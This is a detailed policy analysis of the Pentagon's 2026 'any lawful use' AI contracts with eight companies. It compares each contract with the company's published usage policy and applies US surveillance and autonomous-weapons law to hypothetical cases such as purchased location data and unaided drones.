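SpaceX supplies xAI's Grok model. The best evidence of its terms in May is the February report that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported that the May agreement extended the military's existing use of OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools to everyday operations. This is doubtful for OpenAI, which said its agreement had not changed since March and its tools were not yet running on classified networks. That article is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX signed anything new. Warren asked Hegseth how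 xAI's February terms differed from those announced in May.

It is also unclear who runs Grok on the classified networks. If xAI's staff or software runs it, the company could in principle filter or monitor requests, but if xAI has handed over the weights, it has no more practical control than Nvidia does.

Oracle is mainly a cloud provider in this arrangement. It said its infrastructure would let the Pentagon "build, deploy, and scale any model" while the Pentagon kept control of its own data and architecture. Oracle presented this as an advantage for the customer, but it also means Oracle has little say over which models the Pentagon runs or what they do. The only limit in Oracle's statement is the phrase "for lawful use".

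Oracle may have been added to the list late because of a clerical error. The Pentagon posted that the company had "officially agreed to join", which suggested it had just signed, but Oracle told SecurityWeek that the department had neglected to include it in the first announcement.

### The reported safeguards

TechSpot wrote that several of the companies, which it did not name, had said the Pentagon would not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. OpenAI and Google had made such statements, but there is no sign that Microsoft, AWS, Reflection or Oracle did, and Nvidia's reported terms explicitly allow work on autonomous weapons.

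The other evidence comes from a source who described the unnamed company's agreement to Finley and O'Brien. According to the source, the agreement said there should be human oversight of autonomous and semi-autonomous missions, and it required respect for constitutional rights.

The language on rights closely resembles what Bloomberg reported about Nvidia, so the unnamed company could be Nvidia. If so, its agreement could contain both a commitment to human oversight and permission to develop autonomous weapons. The two are compatible under Pentagon policy, which does not require a person to approve each attack. But the Pentagon may instead have put the same paragraph in several contracts, and no public evidence shows which explanation is right.

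The oversight language, as described, is broader than Anthropic's weapons limit in one way. It covers semi-autonomous missions, such as those in which AI recommends targets and an officer approves them, while Anthropic's limit applied only when no person was involved. But the description does not define oversight, so a supervisor who watches a screen and can cancel an attack might count, even if nobody approves individual targets. It is also unclear whether the word "should" comes from the contract or from the reporters. If it is in the contract, the language could be as hard to enforce as Google's.

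The Pentagon had also offered Anthropic a commitment to "appropriate human oversight" in February, but Anthropic found the wording around it too weak. If the unnamed company accepted something similar, it agreed to a version of an offer that Anthropic had already turned down.

The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) argued that companies' red lines matter only when "enforceable technical and contractual safeguards" support them, and otherwise serve mainly as signals. Nvidia's reported rights clause does poorly by this standard because it repeats existing law and Nvidia has no technical means of checking whether the Pentagon complies. The unnamed company's oversight language might do better if the company hosts its model and can see how the military uses it.

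### Several suppliers and the pressure on Anthropic

The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid "vendor lock", in which a customer depends too heavily on one supplier to leave easily. On the day of the announcement, Michael told CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner", and that the department now had "multiple different paths with open source and proprietary" models. Avoiding such dependence is a sensible aim for any large customer. Models also have different strengths, and Lauren Kahn told DefenseScoop that users who can compare several will learn sooner that AI systems differ in accuracy.

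But the policy also concerned limits on use. One official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon wanted to avoid depending on any single company "or set of limitations". If one company's model refuses a task, staff can try another company's. An analysis from Fudan University also argued that using several suppliers weakens each company's ability to enforce its own usage policy. Open models make this even easier, because the Pentagon can keep using them even if every company that hosts its own model refuses.

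The eight suppliers are not fully independent of one another. Nvidia backs Reflection, and in June Reflection agreed to rent computing power on Nvidia chips from SpaceX for up to $6.3 billion. A shortage of Nvidia's chips or a fault in them could therefore affect several suppliers at once. These ties matter less for limits on use, since renting out computers does not normally give SpaceX a say in how customers use Reflection's models.

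Defence officials also hoped that the deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use", according to the New York Times article in the Miami Herald. Warren worried that the Pentagon was using its talks with other suppliers to pressure Anthropic. Each new supplier makes Anthropic easier to replace and makes its refusal look more unusual. On 1 May, Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

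The pressure was probably weaker than the list of eight names implied. Claude was still running on classified networks, and intelligence analysts still depended on it. The move to ChatGPT and Gemini had run into technical problems, and the cloud companies could not replace Claude by themselves. White House officials, impressed and worried by Anthropic's new Mythos model, were pushing for a compromise.

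The deals could even have helped Anthropic's argument. The New York Times reported that the Pentagon wanted a single standard and was reluctant to give contractual guarantees. If the Pentagon still gave some suppliers binding limits on surveillance and weapons, as the newspaper's mention of similar safeguards might suggest, it would have had more trouble explaining why Anthropic could not have them. If those suppliers got only looser language like Nvidia's, the deals would show that other companies were willing to accept less.

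### The terms company by company

The table covers the seven companies in the original announcement, plus Oracle.

| Company | What it supplies | What is public about its terms | Type of evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Its own Grok models | xAI accepted "all lawful use" in February | Press reporting by Axios | Any conditions, whether the May terms differ, and who runs Grok on the classified networks |
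| OpenAI | Its own models, through the cloud | "All lawful purposes", with conditions on surveillance and weapons | Contract excerpts and the company's account | The clauses on termination, disputes and oversight |
| Google | Its own Gemini models, through an API | "Any lawful government purpose", with no veto and a duty to help adjust filters | Press reporting from unnamed sources; an official confirmed the "lawful use" standard | The full text, and whether Google can monitor use or withdraw |
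| Nvidia | Downloadable Nemotron models | No usage policy or licence limits beyond US law; autonomous weapons development allowed | Press reporting from one unnamed person (ThePrint) | The exact text, and whether it includes any duty of human oversight |
| Reflection | Downloadable models, with none released until October | A "shared understanding" | A company statement to the press (TechSpot) | Whether it signed a binding contract, and on what terms |
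| Microsoft | Cloud computing, other companies' models and its own AI tools | "Lawful operational use" | The Pentagon's release (Department of War) | Whether its earlier terms changed, and whether it can suspend service |
| AWS | Cloud computing and other companies' models | "Lawful operational use" | The Pentagon's release and a general company statement | What the last-minute talks settled, and whether it can suspend service |
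| Oracle | Cloud computing and business software with built-in AI | "For lawful use" | The company's press release (Oracle) | Any further conditions, and whether it can suspend service |

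## How the terms differ from the companies' published usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the version in force on 1 May 2026, prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". Taken literally, this would stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT to help it buy rifles. xAI's rules prohibit critically harming anyone's life, which rules out most combat. A military could not do much of its core work under these terms, so the contracts must depart from the published policies somewhere. Some policies allow for such departures, while others contradict what the company agreed with the Pentagon.

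### How a contract displaces a policy

A usage policy binds a customer only because the customer's contract includes it. For example, an older set of Anthropic's commercial terms incorporates the usage policy "by reference" and allows Anthropic to update it. An ordinary business that signs those terms accepts the current rules and any that Anthropic adds later.

If a government contract does not incorporate the company's usage policy, the policy has no contractual force against the government, even though it is still on the company's website. If a contract does include the policy, the policy may conflict with the contract's own terms on use. Lawyers usually deal with this through an order-of-precedence clause, which ranks the documents that make up a contract. For example, if a signed agreement allows "all lawful purposes" and ranks above the supplier's standard terms, a ban on weapons work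 in those standard terms no longer applies to that customer. OpenAI's published excerpt has no such clause and does not mention the usage policies, so it is unclear how the full contract treats them.

The parties can also keep the policy and negotiate exceptions to particular rules, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. But permission in a contract is of little use if the model still refuses the request, which is one reason for a company to build a separate model for government. Claude Gov, for example, refuses less often than the civilian version.

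Some government contracts instead limit how a company can change its public usage policy. In federal purchasing terms published by Carahsoft, which resells software to government agencies, xAI attaches its acceptable use policy as an exhibit and may update it only "non-materially". xAI's ordinary business terms contain nearly the same sentence but let it update the policy without that restriction. An agency that buys Grok through Carahsoft therefore gets more stable rules than a private business does, but it has to follow them. xAI's published policies ban espionage, so a spy agency would presumably want a different contract. The Pentagon's prototype agreement with xAI is a separate deal, so these terms are not evidence of what it contains.

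### The bans that OpenAI and Google dropped

The terms would have conflicted much more plainly with OpenAI's earlier policy. Until January 2024, the company banned "military and warfare" use of its models, as Biddle noted in his article on the released contracts. Under that ban, even a translation tool for soldiers would have needed an exception.

OpenAI's changelog does not mention the removal. The entry for 10 January 2024 describes an update to make the policies "clearer" and to give "more service-specific guidance". The military was no longer off limits as a customer, but the October 2025 version still banned weapons work. OpenAI could therefore sell the Pentagon software for logistics or cyber defence, but not for missile design, without contradicting its own rules.

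Google had publicly pledged in its AI Principles not to supply AI for surveillance or for technologies meant mainly to injure people or to help others do so directly. It dropped the pledge in 2025, as Biddle also noted. The AI Principles cover Google's own conduct, whereas a usage policy covers its customers' conduct, so the pledge would never have bound the Pentagon. But Google's staff would have had a much stronger argument in April 2026 if the pledge had still been in place. A contract for "any lawful government purpose" would have been hard to reconcile with it, because many lawful military purposes involve injuring people.

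### OpenAI

The October 2025 policy has one rule specifically about governments, which prohibits use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". The rule itself allows OpenAI to approve national security projects, and the company evidently approved the Pentagon's.

OpenAI's public usage policy did not make clear in May what an approval covered. The weapons ban is on the same list as the national security rule, but it is a separate item and has no approval clause. On a strict reading, OpenAI's consent lifts only the national security rule, and the weapons ban still applies. This reading fits the policy's layout, but it would mean that OpenAI could approve a military customer and still forbid much of what militaries do. OpenAI probably assumed that its approval covered whatever the contract allowed.

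The contract departs furthest from the usage policy on weapons. It allows all lawful purposes and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control. An engineer at a private arms company who used ChatGPT to design a missile would violate the usage policy, but the published contract text does not prohibit a Pentagon engineer from doing the same work.

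The policy also protects more people from surveillance than the contract does. It prohibits customers from using the services to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" anyone's private information without authorisation, and customers may "never" use them for real-time biometric identification in public places. The contract's surveillance clause covers only US persons and nationals, so a Pentagon analyst who compiled a profile of a Turkish shipping agent would break the policy without breaching that clause. The contract had to depart from the policy to some extent, because foreign intelligence work largely consists of gathering information about people who have not agreed to it.

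The difference on automated decisions is harder to justify. The policy requires human review before a customer automates "high-stakes decisions" in 13 areas, including national security and law enforcement. The contract prohibits automating a decision only if some existing authority already requires a person to make it. A bank that uses ChatGPT to decide on loans therefore faces a stricter human review requirement than the Pentagon does under the published text.

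According to OpenAI's account, the terms do not conflict with its usage policy on safeguards. The policy prohibits "circumventing our safeguards", and OpenAI says it keeps control of the safety stack. Even the draft language about minimising refusals would not strictly have broken this rule, because the rule does not stop OpenAI from removing safeguards from its own model.

OpenAI does not seem to have relied on its usage policy to protect its red lines, having criticised other laboratories for doing that.

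#### The July principles and the November policy

In July OpenAI published principles for national security work. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) applied them to current partnerships, including the one with the Pentagon. The principles are more detailed than anything in the published contract, and they are stricter than the contract in some respects and more permissive in others.

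OpenAI's principles define domestic surveillance to include surveillance of anyone within a government's jurisdiction. This would protect a foreign student in Ohio, whom the contract's clause leaves out. But the principles rule out only "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring, and some specific abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. An agency with legal authority for a bulk data programme and some internal rules for running it could argue that the programme is neither unauthorised nor unconstrained.

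The principles on force are looser than OpenAI's earlier public statements. They reject weapons that autonomously select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but OpenAI adds that appropriate judgment does not require a human decision on every action. For example, an officer might order a group of drones to attack any tank in a certain valley for the next hour. The officer would have chosen the type of target, the area and the duration, which are the conditions OpenAI lists, so the drones could apparently choose which tanks to hit. OpenAI called the contract's restrictions "consistent with" the principles, but its February red line, "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", would rule out the drones if read literally.

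In another respect the principles are more demanding than Anthropic's weapons limit. They require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and OpenAI says it will consider whether reviewers have the capacity to assess the system's recommendations. This addresses the case of an officer who approves hundreds of targets without time to check them, which Anthropic's limit did not. However, the principles set no numerical thresholds and leave the assessment to OpenAI.

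OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now explains how exceptions work. Under "OpenAI-approved use", the company may exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. It gives national security, intelligence and law enforcement as an example. No such partner is exempt from the principles on the use of force and mass domestic surveillance.

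OpenAI's new policy probably does not change the Pentagon's legal rights. OpenAI signed the agreement nine months before the policy took effect, and it has not published any clause that makes later policies binding on the department. The company could still follow the policy's principles when it configures its safety stack or decides whether to support a project, but only if it has the control over the software that it says it has.

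### xAI

xAI's rules are short and make no allowance for military customers. The policy from xAI (2025) prohibits users from critically harming human life, destroying property or developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction". It has no specific rule against designing conventional weapons. Read literally, a user may design a rifle with Grok but may not use Grok to help shoot someone.

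xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 10 April, is the text dated closest to the May announcement. It repeats the ban on harming human life, prohibits "espionage", and bars high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety or legal rights. The January 2025 policy had no rule on automated decisions. It also listed espionage and spying as examples of illegal activities, which left some room to argue that lawful spying was allowed. The April terms broaden that category to "illegal, harmful, or abusive activities", which weakens the argument.

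The reported "all lawful use" standard conflicts with these rules on lethal force, espionage and automated decisions. It does not necessarily conflict with the rule on safeguards, because a Pentagon contract could easily supply the consent that rule requires. The August 2026 policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) bans circumventing safeguards unless the user belongs to an official red team (a group that tests a system by attacking it) or has "official written consent". The 2025 version required only the company's "official blessing".

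xAI's April terms replace Texas law and Texas courts with federal law for US agencies that cannot legally accept the standard clauses, but they leave the rules on use unchanged. xAI had evidently considered government use of Grok and did not exempt officials from its public rules. However, these terms are for the consumer service, so they cannot override a separately negotiated military agreement.

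### Google

Google's public rules are less specific. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that five AI companies had published by November 2025. They found that Google had no separate policy for Gemini, only a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI with a few specific clauses in each area it covers.

For Google, the paper's table records no category of rule against developing weapons, and none on surveillance or criminal justice. Its text, though, mentions one Google clause against tracking or monitoring people without consent, and some requirements for high-risk uses.

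Google could have a narrow weapons rule even though its entry in Davidson and colleagues' table is blank. They started from Anthropic's terms, the most extensive of the five, and checked the other companies against them. This method can miss a rule that another company words differently or puts elsewhere. The table also shows no weapons rule for xAI, although xAI's policies of January 2025 and August 2026 both ban weapons of mass destruction.

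If the table is right, Google's usage policy has no rule on weapons, and the Pentagon contract is stricter in one respect. The contract states that Google's AI "should not" be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, though that wording probably isn't enforceable.

A conflict over surveillance is more likely. Military agencies often track people without their consent, and a contract for "any lawful government purpose" would let them use Gemini to do so whenever the law allowed it. The reported sentence on mass surveillance would not cover tracking one person, even if it were binding.

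Google's reported duty to adjust its safety filters does not clearly conflict with a published ban on circumventing safeguards, because a customer who asks Google to change a filter is using a contractual right, not tricking the model into answering. The result may be the same, which is a good reason not to be reassured by the ban.

### Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS

Nvidia reportedly promised not to restrict the Pentagon beyond what the law requires, so a rule-by-rule comparison is largely unnecessary. If a public Nemotron licence limits use, the promise removes those limits for the Pentagon. It also seems to protect the department from rules Nvidia might add to later models, which could be why the department wanted the promise.

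Reflection had no released model in May and therefore no model licence to compare with its "shared understanding" with the Pentagon.

It is unknown whether the terms for Microsoft, AWS and Oracle differ from the companies' published usage policies. "Lawful operational use" is the Pentagon's description of the agreements, and a comparison requires the terms themselves. The contracts might incorporate the companies' public rules in full, exclude them or not mention them.

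Other companies' usage policies can still apply on these clouds. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Since November, OpenAI has required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

### Anthropic by the same test

Anthropic's public usage policy would have forbidden much of what the company allowed the Pentagon to do. The version in force in May 2026 had taken effect in September 2025, and Anthropic had announced it in *Usage policy update*. *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes the weapons rule as it stood in spring 2026. Customers could not use Claude to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons" or other systems designed to harm people. The word "illegally" applies only to acquiring weapons, so even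 a licensed arms manufacturer could not use Claude to design them.

But the policy also let Anthropic agree to contracts that adapted the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if the company judged the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. This exception was already in the June 2024 policy, before the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic described early exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as work against human trafficking or covert influence campaigns. The restrictions on weapons stayed in place. By January 2026 the Pentagon's version was much looser and allowed offensive cyber operations.

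Anthropic's current public policy, in force since 12 November, now explicitly prohibits software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". It also lists "battlefield management" as a forbidden kind of surveillance, alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, cites news reports that US Central Command used Claude for target identification and battle simulations during the war with Iran. A commercial customer who did this today would violate several rules. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications, so the company presumably thought its older rules already covered much of this.

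By this test, Anthropic departed from its public policy at least as far as OpenAI did, though under an exception it had disclosed years earlier. Anthropic had already waived most of its prohibitions, and its dispute with the Pentagon was over the last two it wanted to keep.

Anthropic's public policy does not mention those two limits. It broadly bans weapons and surveillance uses, but lets Anthropic relax those bans for governments without stating which restrictions must remain. OpenAI's November policy is more informative on this point because it names restrictions that apply without exception.

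Anthropic's rules on consequential decisions require a "qualified human-in-the-loop" for recommendations in 11 areas, including housing, insurance and medical care, but not national security. A separate rule applies when Claude controls a machine, such as a drone or a mobile robot, without human approval. Someone qualified must be able to stop the machine at any time, and it must stop or go into a safe state if it loses its connection. A warehouse operator must therefore meet a stricter standard than the Pentagon offered in February, when it proposed to keep the ability to disable the AI system only "as appropriate".

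The policy bans bypassing Claude's guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so this rule has an exception of its own.

#### The constitution

Besides its usage policy, Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which readers might expect to protect against military misuse. The 79-page document, released in January 2026, describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters.

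Anthropic's constitution covers its "mainline, general-access Claude models", and the company acknowledges in the text that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic also told TIME that models deployed to the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri calls this "an extraordinary admission", because the published right to refuse may be missing where it would matter most.

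Abiri is right that the constitution gives no assurance about military models, but his claim that it "does not govern" them goes further than Anthropic's words. Anthropic's phrase "wouldn't necessarily" leaves open whether it trained Claude Gov on the same text, a modified version or something else. Abiri's conclusion that the real constraints were contractual holds in each case, because the Pentagon never agreed to the constitution and so could not breach it.

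### The comparison in brief

In this table, "conflict" means the public policy forbids something the military terms appear to allow. "Exception" means the policy already provides a way for the company to permit it, and "silence" means the policy has no specific rule about it. The entries for xAI, Google and Nvidia are based on press reports of their military terms.

| Company | Weapons | Surveillance | High-stakes automated decisions | Getting round safeguards |
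|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conflict in May, unless approval of national security work also covered weapons; exception since November | Conflict in May for people outside the contract's clause, with the same doubt about approval; exception since November | Conflict where no existing rule requires a human decision | No conflict on OpenAI's account |
| xAI | Conflict on lethal force; silence on designing conventional weapons | Conflict on espionage | Conflict | Exception, with the company's consent |
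| Google | Apparently silence | Probable conflict on tracking people without consent | Unknown | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Any licence limit beyond the law removed | Same | Same | Same |
| Reflection | No released model or licence in May | Same | Same | Same |
| Microsoft and AWS | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Exception, but it kept its limit on fully autonomous weapons | Exception, but it kept its limit on mass domestic surveillance | National security not among the listed areas | Exception, with Anthropic's authorisation |

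### What a public policy reveals about military use

A ban in a company's public policy is weak evidence that the military does not use its model in the banned way. OpenAI prohibited weapons work while it had a contract for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic prohibited customers from designing weapons while Claude supported military operations. An outsider could not have worked out the military terms from either policy. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic's policy has no mechanism for disclosing which exceptions the company has granted.

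A use is not necessarily permitted when the published policy omits it, because a contract can add limits that ordinary customers do not have, such as OpenAI's restriction to the cloud. Google's usage policy may have no rule on autonomous weapons, but its Pentagon contract reportedly has at least a statement about them.

Even where a policy applies, companies usually disclose little about how they enforce it. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) examined ten leading developers and found that all of them disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited. Only three disclosed how they enforced the rules, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Those figures are old, and they describe commercial services. Companies can usually see what customers are doing on those services, but often cannot on a classified network.

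Public policies are better evidence about agencies that have no special agreement, because an agency that buys a standard product gets the standard rules. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's ban on surveillance. The Pentagon's exceptions did not help them, and the standard rules evidently had some effect.

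A policy also shows what a company had to give up to make a military deal. For instance, OpenAI's published contract requires less human review from the Pentagon than its policy requires from a bank. Without the policy for comparison, the contract's wording might look like an ordinary safeguard.

Changes to a policy can give some warning of later deals. OpenAI removed its military ban about two years before it agreed to classified work, and Google dropped its pledge the year before it agreed to such work. Neither change proves that the company was planning a particular contract, but each removed an obstacle to one. OpenAI's changelog does not mention removing the ban, so a reader has to compare the old and new texts to notice it.

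## What the law allowed in May 2026, and what changed in June

An "any lawful use" clause restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. American surveillance law has many rules about how an agency may obtain data, but far fewer about what it may do with data it already holds. No US statute bans autonomous weapons, and the most detailed rules on them are in one of the Pentagon's own directives. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update that directive and to make sure no supplier could switch off an AI system the military depends on.

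### What "lawful" covers on surveillance

The Fourth Amendment generally requires the government to get a warrant before it searches someone's home or private papers. In the 1970s the Supreme Court decided that this protection does not cover records people share with a business, such as their bank or phone company. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police needed a warrant to get a week of a suspect's location history from a phone company. But it called its decision narrow and did not rule on collection for national security.

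*Carpenter* was about records that the government had forced a company to hand over. The Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers concluded that the ruling does not apply when an agency buys records, and the Supreme Court had not decided the question by May 2026. A 1986 law bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving the government most customer records, but it does not cover a data broker that got its data from a weather app. A Pentagon office might therefore need a warrant to demand someone's location history from Verizon, but not to buy much the same history from a broker.

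The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 covers wiretaps and similar surveillance inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The government generally has to persuade a special court that its target is a foreign power or someone working for one. In 2008 Congress added Section 702 so that the government could collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The Act's definition of electronic surveillance does not clearly cover buying a database.

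Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs most intelligence collection that the Act doesn't cover, especially abroad. It lets agencies collect and keep information about Americans only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The Pentagon's procedures, which date from 2016, treat information that anyone can buy as publicly available, which makes it subject to relatively loose rules. The procedures prohibit collection solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as protests, and call for extra care when a collection is unusually large or sensitive. The executive branch can change both the order and the procedures without Congress.

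Agencies also get Americans' data through incidental collection. If the NSA lawfully targets a foreigner who emails a cousin in Chicago, it gets the cousin's messages too. It can keep some of this material and, under certain rules, search it later. Analysts can read only a small part of what the government collects this way, but an AI model could read nearly all of it.

Most of these rules depend on how an agency got its data and whom it was targeting at the time. They put much less restriction on an analyst who combines several lawful datasets and asks a model to infer who is pregnant, in debt or opposed to the government. Amodei described this gap in February.

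### What "lawful" covers on weapons

The laws of war apply to autonomous weapons as to any others. Attackers may aim only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. None of these rules expressly requires a person to choose each target. A commander who released a drone that could not tell a tank from a school bus would violate them, but a drone that reliably made such distinctions might be legal to use without human supervision.

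Congress has mostly asked the Pentagon for information about autonomous weapons. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and report each year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The Pentagon must also tell Congress about waivers.

The directive is the closest thing to a detailed American rulebook. Its current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets after activation "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon meets this definition even if someone is watching it and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of tanks, but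 not all tanks of a given model. OpenAI's July principles would apparently allow drones that could attack any tank in a certain valley for an hour. Under the directive, these drones would be autonomous weapons because no operator would have selected the particular tanks.

The directive does not ban either type. When the Pentagon released this version, Michael Horowitz, who ran the policy office responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon,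 without approving each attack.

Some other requirements are more concrete. The military has to test weapons under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who is trying to defeat them. If a weapon can't finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request more input. Operators need clear procedures for switching it off, and lawyers must check that it complies with the laws of war.

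Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. Emil Michael, who led the talks with Anthropic, was the under secretary for research and engineering, so development would need his approval. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The Department of Defense gives nobody outside the government a role in either decision.

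Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review, and neither do some supervised defensive weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or ship. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need". The separate requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review still apply after such a waiver, but the Pentagon can rewrite those too, or waive them through Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board.

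The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons. For example, it would not apply to an AI agent that chose and attacked computer networks by itself.

### Three cases under four texts

The four texts are a bare "any lawful use" clause, the terms OpenAI published, the terms The Information reported for Google, and Anthropic's two limits. Results differ quite a lot from text to text for surveillance and for a fully autonomous drone, but they are almost the same when an officer approves targets that an AI system has ranked.

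#### Purchased location data

Suppose a Pentagon office buys the phone locations of ten million Americans and asks a model to find everyone who regularly visits certain mosques and has recently travelled abroad. The office says it is looking for a foreign terrorist network. It would not need a warrant under the Defense Intelligence Agency's reading of *Carpenter*. Its lawyers would still have to check the project against the Pentagon's procedures on Americans' data, and the search might raise a First Amendment problem because it singles out a religion. But the lawyers could plausibly conclude that the search was legal if the office showed a real intelligence purpose.

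An "any lawful use" clause with no other limits permits the search once the lawyers approve it. A supplier that disagrees has to show that the search is illegal, and it has little case law to rely on.

OpenAI's February text would probably have permitted the search too. The March additions appear to forbid it, since they prohibit deliberate tracking with purchased data. But the Pentagon could argue that it was looking for foreigners, or that a single database search is neither tracking nor surveillance. Google's reported text discourages domestic mass surveillance but does not prohibit it, so Google could object but could not claim a breach.

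Anthropic's surveillance limit forbids this search on any reasonable reading of "mass", because the model would be examining the movements of ten million people. If the office instead bought one suspected spy's location history, Anthropic's limit would probably permit the model to examine it, because Anthropic allowed lawful counterintelligence. OpenAI's text does not contain the word "mass" and, read literally, might forbid even that.

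#### A drone that attacks unaided

In the second case, the military releases a drone over a battlefield. The drone identifies vehicles and destroys those it classifies as hostile, and nobody approves or supervises its targeting. Under current policy the drone would need legal review, testing and the approval of senior officials, unless the deputy secretary waived that approval. If it passed, no American statute would stop the military from using it.

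An "any lawful use" clause with no other limits permits the drone as long as it complies with the laws of war. Even if the Pentagon skipped the senior review, the supplier might have no grounds to object under its contract, because violating a department policy is not necessarily illegal.

OpenAI's clause applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires "human judgment" and imposes no general requirement of human control. The Pentagon could therefore argue that OpenAI's prohibition does not apply to the drone. OpenAI would reply that the parties must have meant the directive's standard, since the clause would otherwise prohibit almost nothing. That argument is reasonable, but even if it succeeded, a drone that passed the Pentagon's review would presumably meet the standard. OpenAI supplies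 its models only through the cloud, which is a better obstacle than the clause if the drone needs a model on board.

Google's text discourages using its AI in this drone without "appropriate human oversight and control". The word "control" makes the sentence stricter than the directive, but the Pentagon has not promised to follow Google's text.

Anthropic's weapons limit clearly forbids the drone. The limit applies less clearly if a soldier watches the drone on a screen and can cancel an attack. The directive would still classify the drone as autonomous, but Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those with no person involved, and the soldier is arguably involved.

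#### Targets that an AI system ranks and an officer approves

In the third case, a model combines drone video, intercepted messages and satellite images into a list of 300 possible targets, ranked by importance. An officer reviews the list and approves 80 strikes in an afternoon.

The laws of war make the officer responsible for taking feasible precautions, but they do not specify how many minutes to spend on each target. The directive probably does not apply if the model runs on a computer at headquarters and is not part of a weapon. If the Pentagon did treat the model and the missiles as a single system, that system would still be semi-autonomous, and there would be no senior review, as long as the officer really selected the targets. The definition of a semi-autonomous system explicitly allows software to identify possible targets and point them out to an operator.

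All four texts permit this. OpenAI's clauses on weapons and automated decisions do not apply because a person directs the strikes and makes the decisions, and Anthropic's limit does not apply for the same reason. Google's text mentions target selection, so it might discourage the strikes if the officer's review was too hasty to count as appropriate oversight, but it would not forbid them.

Some analysts think this is a mistake in how the Pentagon defines a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, it would have to test such software as a weapon. It would also have to decide whether an officer who approves 80 strikes in an afternoon is selecting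 targets or merely confirming the model's selections.

| | Bare "any lawful use" clause | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms | Anthropic's two limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI analysis of purchased location data on Americans | Permits it if it is legal, which Pentagon lawyers judge first | Appear to forbid deliberate tracking; unclear for single searches or a search for foreigners | Discourage it on a mass scale, but do not bind the Pentagon | Forbid it on a mass scale, with no stated threshold |
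| A drone that selects and attacks targets unaided | Permits it | Permit it unless law or policy requires human control | Discourage it without appropriate oversight, but do not bind the Pentagon | Forbid it; unclear if a person supervises |
| AI-ranked targets that an officer approves | Permits it | Permit it | Permit it, and at most discourage it if the review is too hasty | Permit it |

### What NSPM-11 ordered

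On 5 June, five weeks after the Pentagon announced its agreements, Trump signed an order on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) addresses a worry Michael had raised after the Venezuela raid, that a supplier might interfere with an AI system during an operation, but it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use".

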